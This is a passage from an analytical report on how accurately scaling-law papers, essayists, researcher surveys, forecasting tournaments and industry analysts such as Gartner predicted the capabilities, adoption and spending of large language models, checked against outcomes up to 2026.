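| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 150 billion (close to GPT-3's size) | 1.62 | 20% |
| 1.5 trillion | 1.36 | 26% |

In January 2020, only the first row was within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested. The other rows were extrapolations. Four months later, GPT-3's results confirmed that the trend continued to roughly the third row.

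For computing power, Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of only 0.050 in the same formula, so halving the loss would take about a million times more computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that large multiples of computing power generally produce modest reductions in loss. It also advises treating such a law as a local description of the experiments, since the slope can differ under other conditions.

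Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually, because even a perfect model can't always predict the next word. They calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and thought transformers might reach their best performance there. GPT-3 had about a sixth as many parameters. The paper that enthusiasts were quoting in mid-2020 therefore also gave cautious readers a reason to suspect that the curve would flatten soon.

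*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended that a developer with ten times more computing power make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to models such as GPT-3. DeepMind researchers later trained over 400 models and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that model size and text should grow equally, which means about three times more of each for the same tenfold increase in computing power.

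The scaling law correctly implied that scale would help, but it was wrong about the best way to scale. Forecasts that models would improve held up after the law was corrected, but forecasts of parameter counts, such as Hogarth and Benaich's prediction of a ten-trillion-parameter model, did not.

### What the formula left out

A lower loss means a model predicts the next word piece better, but it is not obvious how that makes the model more useful to people. Kaplan and colleagues compared improvements in loss to economic growth, whose smooth rise doesn't show which inventions are behind it. They warned that "smooth improvements in language model loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

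In 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave an example of how a developer watching a language model's loss, or average error, could miss the moment when the model learned to keep track of people. Suppose a text contains the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things". One model matches the pronoun to the name, and another picks "he" or "she" at random. Any reader would notice the second model's mistakes at once, but the two models differ by only one letter in a long sentence, so their average errors are almost the same.

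*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* provided another basis for forecasting, because it gave the scores of all eight model sizes on many tests. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an online post, extended those scores to larger models, noting that the scaling laws don't predict them directly. Extrapolating test scores is a better way to forecast skills than using the scaling laws, but it works only for skills that already have tests. Gwern noticed that nothing in GPT-3's raw scores on the standard tests would have led anyone to expect its jokes and poems.

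The formula also does not predict when a model will reach a given size, because that depends on when a company decides to pay for it. The formula relates only loss to size. It does not predict demand either, so an analyst could have accepted every number in the paper without knowing whether anyone would pay for a chatbot.

### Gwern Branwen's essay

Gwern first wrote about GPT-3's significance in the newsletter *May 2020 News* and expanded the argument in an essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that simple networks become more intelligent as developers enlarge them, with no need for cleverer designs. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 used an obsolete design, trained in the simplest possible way, "and the scaling curves still are not bending!"

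Gwern admitted to having thought, before GPT-3, that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters, because several large models of 2019 and early 2020 had suggested that the returns were shrinking. After GPT-3, Gwern argued that models with trillions of parameters were feasible for perhaps $10 million to $100 million. GPT-4 cost somewhat over $100 million, so Gwern's estimate was far closer than the dollar per 1,000 parameters in Hogarth and Benaich's 2020 deck.

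One of the essay's calculations contains an error that weakens its argument. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and that another thousandfold increase in computing power would bring it to about 1.24. But the 3.3 is in bits, while the other figures are in natural logarithms. In the same unit, GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so GPT-3 cut the loss by about 25%, and the next step would cut it by 28%. If the first cut was enough for a model to start learning tasks from examples, people should have expected something comparable from the second.

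In the essay, Gwern answers "I don't know" to the question of what larger models would learn, and "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone knows.

Gwern was most clearly wrong about other companies. Gwern thought few organisations would change their research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and that Google's two AI laboratories lacked the vision to compete. Two years later, Gwern reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that both laboratories were prioritising scaling and that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3.

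In its forecasts for the next two years, the 2022 follow-up correctly predicted that video generation would be the next field to succeed. It was also right to suggest that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. But Gwern expected the large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. In a later note on the page, Gwern calls this "the most important wrong prediction".

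### Daniel Kokotajlo's story

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imaginary history of the next five years. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI, and wrote the piece for a workshop. He described 2022, treated that description as true, described 2023, and so on. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story.

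Several people have since checked Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a LessWrong post, graded about 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, including seven of nine for 2022, half for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader thought the technical claims held up better than those about society. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about the misses in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

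| Year in the story | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies train their models further to make engaging chatbots | Right: ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of the year |
| 2023 | "The hype is insane now", and revenue repays training costs within about a year | Right: OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by December |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5×10^25 calculations | Close: a reader of the LessWrong post put Grok-2, from Elon Musk's xAI, at 3×10^25 |
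| 2024 | Companies train nothing substantially bigger, and the chip shortage eases | Wrong: some models were bigger and the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the US controls began in late 2022 |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into rival territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers let models work longer on each answer, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating copies | Right: reasoning models and AI agents |
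| 2025 | AI learns the board game Diplomacy, and this training leads to useful agents | Wrong: an AI played it well in 2022, and agents came from training on coding, mathematics and web research |
| 2026 | AI assistants do valuable work and the stock market soars, but world growth is no faster | Right, apart from a possible small effect on growth |

Kokotajlo told Collier that the story had slightly underestimated AI's spread, including its effect on growth. The number of users is the clearest example. In the story, growth in chatbot use slows by 2024 because most people who want a chatbot already have one.

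Kokotajlo's explanation of the method is more useful to other forecasters than the score. Kokotajlo started with a model that predicts text well. The obvious next step was to train it to produce good text, which gives a chatbot. The steps after that were to let the model write notes to itself and search the web before answering, and then to have several copies check one another's work. Each step followed from technology that already existed in 2021. Kokotajlo said the exact years were partly luck.

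### Was the capability foreseeable?

The public evidence gave forecasters writing in 2017 or 2018 little basis for anticipating the rise of large language models. The best evidence of that time suggested that language models would improve slowly, and McKinsey's experts had not seen the transformer when they gave their forecast dates.

The omission is much harder to excuse from mid-2020 onward. The formula was public, GPT-3 had followed it, and by March 2021 a free report for general readers had charted the effect. Two months later, Gartner forecast that companies would turn to small data. Kokotajlo's story also shows that someone reading the published research could get the general direction and several details right.

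In the forecasters' defense, well-informed people disagreed about the same evidence. Gwern recalled that most researchers had scoffed at the GPT-3 paper and that the consensus was that it was disappointing. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a careful essay written after GPT-3's release, argued that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like reasoning, but this would lead to little. That position was sensible then, though it has turned out wrong. Nobody had shown that a lower loss would bring reasoning, and Gwern listed similar doubts about whether the necessary text existed and whether the design could handle abstraction, however large the model.

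Hindsight also makes the evidence look stronger than it was. Gwern described how, within months, once people had seen what GPT-3 could do, researchers who had ignored the paper were saying they had predicted it all along and that it was an obvious extrapolation. The successful forecasters are also a biased sample, because people remember Gwern and Kokotajlo for having been right. Someone who wrote an equally detailed essay in 2021 predicting an age of virtual reality is probably forgotten.

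Even so, industry forecasters could have covered the scaling hypothesis without settling the argument. An analyst in late 2020 who thought the sceptics were probably right, and gave the hypothesis one chance in four, still had good reason to tell clients that a general-purpose tool for writing and programming was possible. That possibility arguably deserved more of their attention than the metaverse. Many experts also doubted the technology, so the analysts' main failure was giving it so little space.

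### Was the take-up foreseeable?

OpenAI's staff were the people best placed to predict ChatGPT's popularity, because they had the model, the product and the results of private tests. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a Fortune article, describes how little they expected. The first testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about, so OpenAI switched for a while to building expert chatbots for particular professions. That effort ran into trouble, partly for lack of data, and the company released the general chatbot almost as a last resort. Its president, Greg Brockman, admitted he had doubted it would work. Altman had expected about a tenth of the excitement that followed.

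Other evidence supports the executives' claim that ChatGPT's success surprised them, though they had something to gain by saying so and OpenAI was raising money at the time. Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, quotes an account in which employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, a tenth of the number who used it in the first five days. Altman's "one order of magnitude less" would have matched that guess.

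OpenAI's financial documents, which Kahn saw, are even better evidence because they guided decisions. Two months after the launch, OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. By the end of 2023, it was taking in about $167 million a month, a rate of over $2 billion a year. OpenAI underestimated its revenue by that much with a million users already signed up, so analysts can hardly be blamed for not forecasting the speed of adoption a year or two earlier.

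Some early signs suggested that people would want such products. Kokotajlo wrote in a note to the 2021 story that chatbots in China already had ten million active users and a market worth $420 million a year, and predicted that the global market would grow faster than the 30% a year analysts were projecting. Copilot showed that programmers would accept suggestions from a language model. Even the sceptical essay predicted that people would make "wonderful new things" with larger models. A forecaster could have predicted a market from this evidence, but hardly one that would include a billion people by 2026.

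GPT-3 was evidence against rapid take-up. Developers had been able to use it since 2020, yet OpenAI was on course for less than $30 million of revenue in 2022. Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page, and argues that nobody, including at OpenAI, realised how popular that would be. Even an analyst who had followed the research perfectly could have missed ChatGPT's popularity by watching for better models, because the public came largely when a model became easier to access.

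Users turned out to tolerate ChatGPT's mistakes because it was free and quick, although its unreliability had also seemed like a good reason to expect that few people would use it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly told the New York Times in December 2022 that the technology was unreliable, and repeated the point three years later (*Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*).

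### Was the spending foreseeable?

The scaling laws gave companies a reason to spend, since more computing power reliably produced a better model. They also implied that each further improvement would cost many times more than the last. People who accepted this predicted the cost of training fairly well. Gwern's range for a trillion-parameter model reached $100 million. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest models of 2023 would cost "hundreds of millions of dollars", which was somewhat high for GPT-4 but the right order of magnitude.

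Kokotajlo had drawn on the work of Ajeya Cotra, who published a long forecast of AI progress in 2020. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander judged that Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had come close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. He credited them with more or less predicting the data-centre boom. But they greatly underestimated how quickly researchers would find ways to train models with less computation, assuming gains of 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%.

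Cotra's estimate shows that a serious spending forecast was possible before ChatGPT, though it came from a researcher and not an analyst firm. It covered only what companies would pay for a single training run. The largest technology companies plan to spend far more than that in 2026, and much of the money spent on AI goes to running models for customers. That spending depended on adoption, which OpenAI itself had underestimated by a factor of ten.

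## How AI researchers and forecasting tournaments did

People remember Gwern and Kokotajlo because they were right, so it is fairer to compare the analyst firms with groups whose forecasts stayed on record whether right or wrong. AI researchers have answered several large surveys about when machines would master particular tasks. Experienced forecasters have entered tournaments in which they give probabilities for defined events and organisers score them on the results. Despite their expertise, both groups mostly expected language models to improve more slowly than they did.

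### Three surveys of researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers with various colleagues since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, which went to researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third. The wording of most questions hardly changed between rounds.

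| Round | Who received it | Replies | Year with an even chance that machines outdo people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two | About 740 (17%) | 2060 |
| October 2023 | About 18,500 authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |

The date in the last column moved by one year over the six years in which the field went from early neural translation to GPT-3. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also reports a date of 2060, from a separate survey in late 2019 that used the slightly easier standard of "every or almost every task".

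The last column is probably the least reliable part of the surveys. In 2016 respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every *task* within 45 years, but at every *occupation* only within 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should be close. In 2023 researchers who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied 34 years. Many respondents evidently had no settled view and made up a number on the spot.

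The narrower questions are more useful. Respondents estimated when AI could do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, though each person saw only a few of them. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. For writing a history essay that would earn high marks at school, the median respondent in 2016 gave a 10% chance of feasibility within two years, 50% within seven and 90% within 15.

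Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave 2026 for the essay. The median answer of seven years gives 2023. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement, so two people can quote different dates from the same survey.

### Essays, questions and code

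The table shows the tasks closest to what LLMs do, with both versions of the 2016 dates. The last column follows Asterisk's 2023 grading of the tasks.

| Task | 2016, fitted date | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using the internet | 2023 | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
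| Answer open-ended factual questions the same way | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |

The researchers' median answers in 2016 were exactly right about the essay and one year too early about simple factual questions. The fitted dates for the five completed tasks were all one to four years too late, a far smaller error than McKinsey's.

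Grace's team also deserves credit for naming essay writing, programming and open-ended question answering as separate things to watch in 2016. Gartner's list that year included smart dust.

It is less clear whether the researchers understood what was coming. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* graded all 32 tasks in February 2023. It judged that ten had become feasible, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' probabilities, and gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would become feasible, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

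The researchers' forecasts were a little better than that comparison suggests, because the grading method rounded many of their probabilities down to 10%. They still got the order wrong in a familiar way, expecting a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant four years before a program could write a good school essay. Rethink Priorities found that progress in text and coding had been faster than the researchers expected, and progress in games and robotics slower.

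The graders disagreed about the essay. Rethink Priorities' analyst asked a history teacher to mark an essay by ChatGPT, and the teacher gave it five out of nine, a solid pass but not a high mark. The analyst thought GPT-4, released a few weeks later, would qualify.

The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much worse. The survey closed about three months before ChatGPT appeared, and ChatGPT immediately met five of the survey's milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Asterisk counted nine milestones that arrived early, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving by the time they did. Programs had already met some of the milestones when the researchers made their forecasts. The researchers expected a program to write simple Python code in 2025, though GitHub had released Copilot a year before the survey, and to win at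 top-level poker in 2027, though one had beaten champions in 2019.

Questions about finished tasks may have confused people, but that can't explain their answers on the five milestones ChatGPT met, which were still open when the survey was taken. Asterisk suggests that respondents were choosing a number of years rather than a date. If "hard, but people are working on it" translates to about six years, a researcher will answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. The forecast for the median task moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, about half of what a fixed number of years would produce. If Asterisk's explanation is right, much of the 2016 researchers' accuracy was luck, because their usual number of years happened to end close to ChatGPT's release.

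By October 2023 the researchers had used ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they expected machines to outdo people at everything 13 years sooner than they had before. Their dates for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. On tasks new to the 2023 survey, they gave at least an even chance that by 2028 an AI system could, without human help, build a website with working payments, or download a language model and improve it with further training. By 2026 the best models often finished software jobs that take a skilled person a day, so both forecasts were probably at least a year too late.

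Their error in mathematics looks far larger. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a famous unsolved problem by 2050. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the estimate was about 2054 in a further round in December 2024. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came 21 months after researchers had estimated it was about 30 years away. McKinsey's experts had made an error of about the same size on language, but they had less evidence.

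### Forecasting test scores

Test scores are less open to dispute than judgments of essay quality. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores that AI would reach on four tests by 30 June 2022 and in later years. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, were for language models. MATH consists of contest mathematics problems that are not multiple-choice, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

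When the forecasters began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. They predicted it would be 12.7% in June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. Steinhardt (2022) wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH was "much faster than predicted".

The error on MATH was so large partly by chance, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast would have been much closer. But the forecasters had also predicted 52% for 2025, and models nearly reached that three years early.

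The forecasters' two large errors were both about language models. On the remaining tests, they slightly underestimated progress in recognising actions in video and overestimated progress in recognising images altered to fool the system.

Asking experts would not have helped either. Steinhardt, whose group had created MATH, found the forecast of 52% by 2025 hard to believe in 2021 because it was so high. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalled that the experts consulted informally had also underestimated progress.

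Forecasters who predicted low scores on the MATH test had published evidence for doing so. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the test, reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that better methods would be needed as well as larger models. But the early results came from models that had not been asked to write out their working, or to attempt a problem many times and keep the most common answer. Both methods raised scores a great deal within a year, and forecasters could not have estimated the size of those gains from the earlier trend.

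One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in*, wrote that Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, so some had to express more confidence than they had. The participant thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but almost certainly not the MATH one.

### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade one another. The tournament began in June 2022, and participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, 30 days before ChatGPT's release. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published scores for the first 38 questions to be resolved.

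The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A low figure means the group thought the outcome very unlikely.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
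| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The climate questions suggest that the experts may have done better on these outcomes because they expected faster progress in their own field, rather than because they knew more about it. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines that take carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

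In both AI and climate, the experts were more optimistic about their own technology than the superforecasters were, which made their forecasts less wrong on AI but more wrong on climate. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, but four questions are too few to tell whether their optimism came from knowledge or enthusiasm.

The institute also found that individual forecasters did no better than either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. But many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and simple rules are hard to beat on those.

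### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

The tournament closed too early to show whether forecasters learned from ChatGPT. Evidence on that comes from the institute's newer panel, LEAP, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions about AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
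|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
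| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

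The finding about company leaders is the hardest to check. They didn't answer the panel's questions or give probabilities, so Todd had to decide which of their remarks counted and when each had come true. They also have an obvious reason to be optimistic, whatever the evidence. When progress is very fast, people who habitually promise too much will seem to have foresight, and 18 months is a short time to tell the difference. Todd also has some stake in the finding, having argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. However, Todd openly admits in the review to having made wrong predictions too.

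Some forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and others, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best model scored 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

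Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared.

### Why better methods still gave late dates

The tournaments have several things that industry forecasts lack. Each question names a measure and a deadline, so it is clear what would count as a hit, which was not true of Gartner's forecast about "small and wide" data. Forecasters give probabilities, as McKinsey did not, so a reader can distinguish an expert who gave 21% from a superforecaster who gave 9%, although both thought the event unlikely. Several groups answer the same question at the same time, so a client can see which of them to trust on a subject. The researcher surveys also use defined questions and probabilities, but they don't score the answers. The organisers in 2023 paid respondents $50 for a reply, regardless of its accuracy.

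These features make errors visible. They don't supply information that nobody has, and they can't correct a mistaken idea of how progress works.

Todd identifies one such idea. Suppose a model scores 3% on a new test and 6% six months later. If the score keeps rising by three points every six months, it will be 15% two years after the first test, but if it keeps doubling, it will be 48%. Both forecasts fit the first two scores, and the cautious one feels more responsible when scores are low. Until late 2025, Todd made the mistake of expecting constant gains, and was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last.

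Superforecasters have another reason to underestimate the pace of progress. They typically start from a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases, and adjust it for the details. This works well on questions such as whether a government will fall this year, because there are many past governments and most survived the year. It was less useful in 2022 for predicting a language model's score in 2024, because the comparable cases were a few years of tests on much smaller models.

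Combining forecasts should help, and in the 2022 tournament the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If everyone has read the same paper reporting disappointing results on a test, their errors tend to go in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove them.

As with McKinsey's list of skills, one kind of model improved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, so the three misses are closer to one large surprise than to three. This partly excuses the forecasters of 2022, but it is less of an excuse for the 2025 panel, which had seen the surprise and still underestimated progress.

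The tournament's next questions are due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of AI, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

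## Forecasts made in 2023 and 2024, checked in 2026

Analysts and investors, like the LEAP panel, could learn from ChatGPT. From 2023 on, it took no foresight to name language models as an important technology and very little to rank them first, so the only test of whether industry forecasts improved is how well they predicted timing and size. Most of the deadlines that firms set for their forecasts in 2023 and 2024 have passed or will pass this month.

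### Gartner's percentages

Gartner continued to publish forecasts that gave a percentage and a deadline, as it had before ChatGPT. The table includes two forecasts from 2025 about AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps without supervision.

| Gartner's forecast | Published | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of enterprises will have used generative AI models or put applications containing them into service, up from under 5% | October 2023 | "By 2026" | Almost certainly true, on very loose wording |
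| Traditional search engine volume will drop 25% | February 2024 | "By 2026" | Probably false, but poorly measured |
| Companies will abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept | July 2024 | End of 2025 | Probably true, but unconfirmed |
| Companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects | June 2025 | End of 2027 | Open |
| 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents, up from under 5% | August 2025 | End of 2026 | Due this month |

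The 80% forecast was easy to meet. Gartner (2023) counted any enterprise that had used a model once, so a bank with 50,000 staff would qualify if one team had sent a few requests to GPT-4. A company could also qualify by renewing its office software, since Gartner (2025) expected the vast majority of enterprise applications to include an AI assistant by the end of 2025. McKinsey's survey figure, which required regular use, had already reached 65% in early 2024. Gartner's starting figure of under 5% also looks too low compared with McKinsey's April 2023 survey.

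Buyers would have learned more from a forecast of how deeply companies would use the technology. In a later survey, Gartner found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach, and that about 11% did not know what their own function spent on AI in 2025. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz said on a September 2026 podcast that the average American company spends $12 per employee per month on AI, and the top 1% spend $7,000. Those figures can't both be right if the companies are of similar size, because the top 1% alone would raise the average to $70. The $12 is probably the typical company's spending, or else the heavy spenders are tiny. Either way, a few firms use AI far more than the rest.

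Critics doubted Gartner's (2024) search forecast as soon as it was published. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* called it aggressive, because Microsoft had added a chatbot to Bing in 2023 and gained hardly any search share. Search Engine Journal objected that Gartner was assuming search engines would stay the same. That was a good objection, because Google now writes AI answers on its own search page. The same article argued that AI answers cost too much to replace ordinary search, but this turned out to matter much less because companies gave the answers away anyway.

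Evidence about the outcome is thin. AI CERTs, a certification company citing other sources, reported that chatbots handled about 3% of all lookups after their visits grew by 81% in a year. Even if all those lookups had replaced searches, search engines would have lost only about 3% of their volume. *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?* (Vellante, 2026) reports that Google's advertising results disappointed investors in October 2026, but that is far short of the 25% drop in searches that Gartner forecast. Gartner could still claim its forecast was right by arguing that a Google search with an AI answer on top is no longer "traditional".

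The forecast that at least 30% of projects would be abandoned has a different weakness. A proof of concept is a small trial to find out whether an idea works, so a company that tries ten ideas and keeps the best three has abandoned 70% of them and may be satisfied with the result. Gartner (2024) attributed the expected abandonments to poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value, but its release included no rate for ordinary software trials to compare with. The forecast also set no upper limit, so it would be correct even if 95% of projects were abandoned.

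That higher number comes from MIT research cited in Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *At some point you've got to make money*, in which 95% of organisations reported zero return on their AI pilots. Companies may not have dropped all the pilots that earned no return. Still, if the MIT figure is anywhere near right, the 30% forecast was cautious.

Gartner's estimates of market size are still hard to use. In July 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that customers would spend $23.4 billion on generative AI foundation models that year, up from $11.4 billion in 2025. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue (their latest month's revenue times twelve) of $100 billion, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year, so they had probably taken in around $35 billion in seven months. Gartner must be leaving out much of what the two companies sell, presumably chat subscriptions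 and coding tools, which it may count as applications. That definition is legitimate, but a client who took the figure for the size of the language-model business would underestimate it by a factor of three or more.

### Generative AI in the trough

Gartner's Hype Cycle chart is also a forecast of market mood. In the summer of 2024 it showed generative AI just past the Peak of Inflated Expectations and heading down. Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) reported that AI had already "hit rock bottom", but the entry in the Trough of Disillusionment was cloud AI services, meaning ready-made AI tools that companies rent from cloud providers. Generative AI followed in 2025, when the Financial Times' *Generative AI’s rapid journey through the ‘hype cycle’* described it as "now sliding into the Trough of Disillusionment".

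Gartner defines the trough as the phase when the original excitement wears off and early adopters report performance problems and low returns. Its research chief, Chris Howard, described it in FutureCIO's *Simplifying amidst growing AI complexity* as the point where "some of the magic wears off". The part about early adopters fits corporate buyers well. According to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025), Gartner found that the average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, yet fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results.

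ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026) reported that Daryl Plummer, who had told the joke about bots and spouses ten years earlier, and his colleague Kristin Moyer judged AI and its main developers not yet mature enough for corporate use. They were speaking at a Gartner conference in September 2026. In the introduction to its AI chart that year, Gartner (2026) described investment as strong and value as "uneven".

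The first half of the definition fits much less well, because there is little sign that excitement has worn off:

- More than a billion people were using AI by December 2026.
- AI went from a silver-medal score at a school mathematics olympiad in July 2024 to solving open research problems by 2026.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was $3.4 billion in June 2024, and two years later OpenAI and Anthropic together were at $100 billion.
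- Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...".

The technology didn't stall. Anyone who took "trough" to describe model capabilities or investment would have been badly wrong in both 2024 and 2025.

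Andreessen Horowitz's spending figures may explain how corporate buyers could be disappointed while the companies selling to them grew thirtyfold. If a small minority of firms, many of them probably in software, spend hundreds of times as much as the typical firm, revenue can soar while surveys, which count each company once regardless of its spending, find most chief executives unimpressed.

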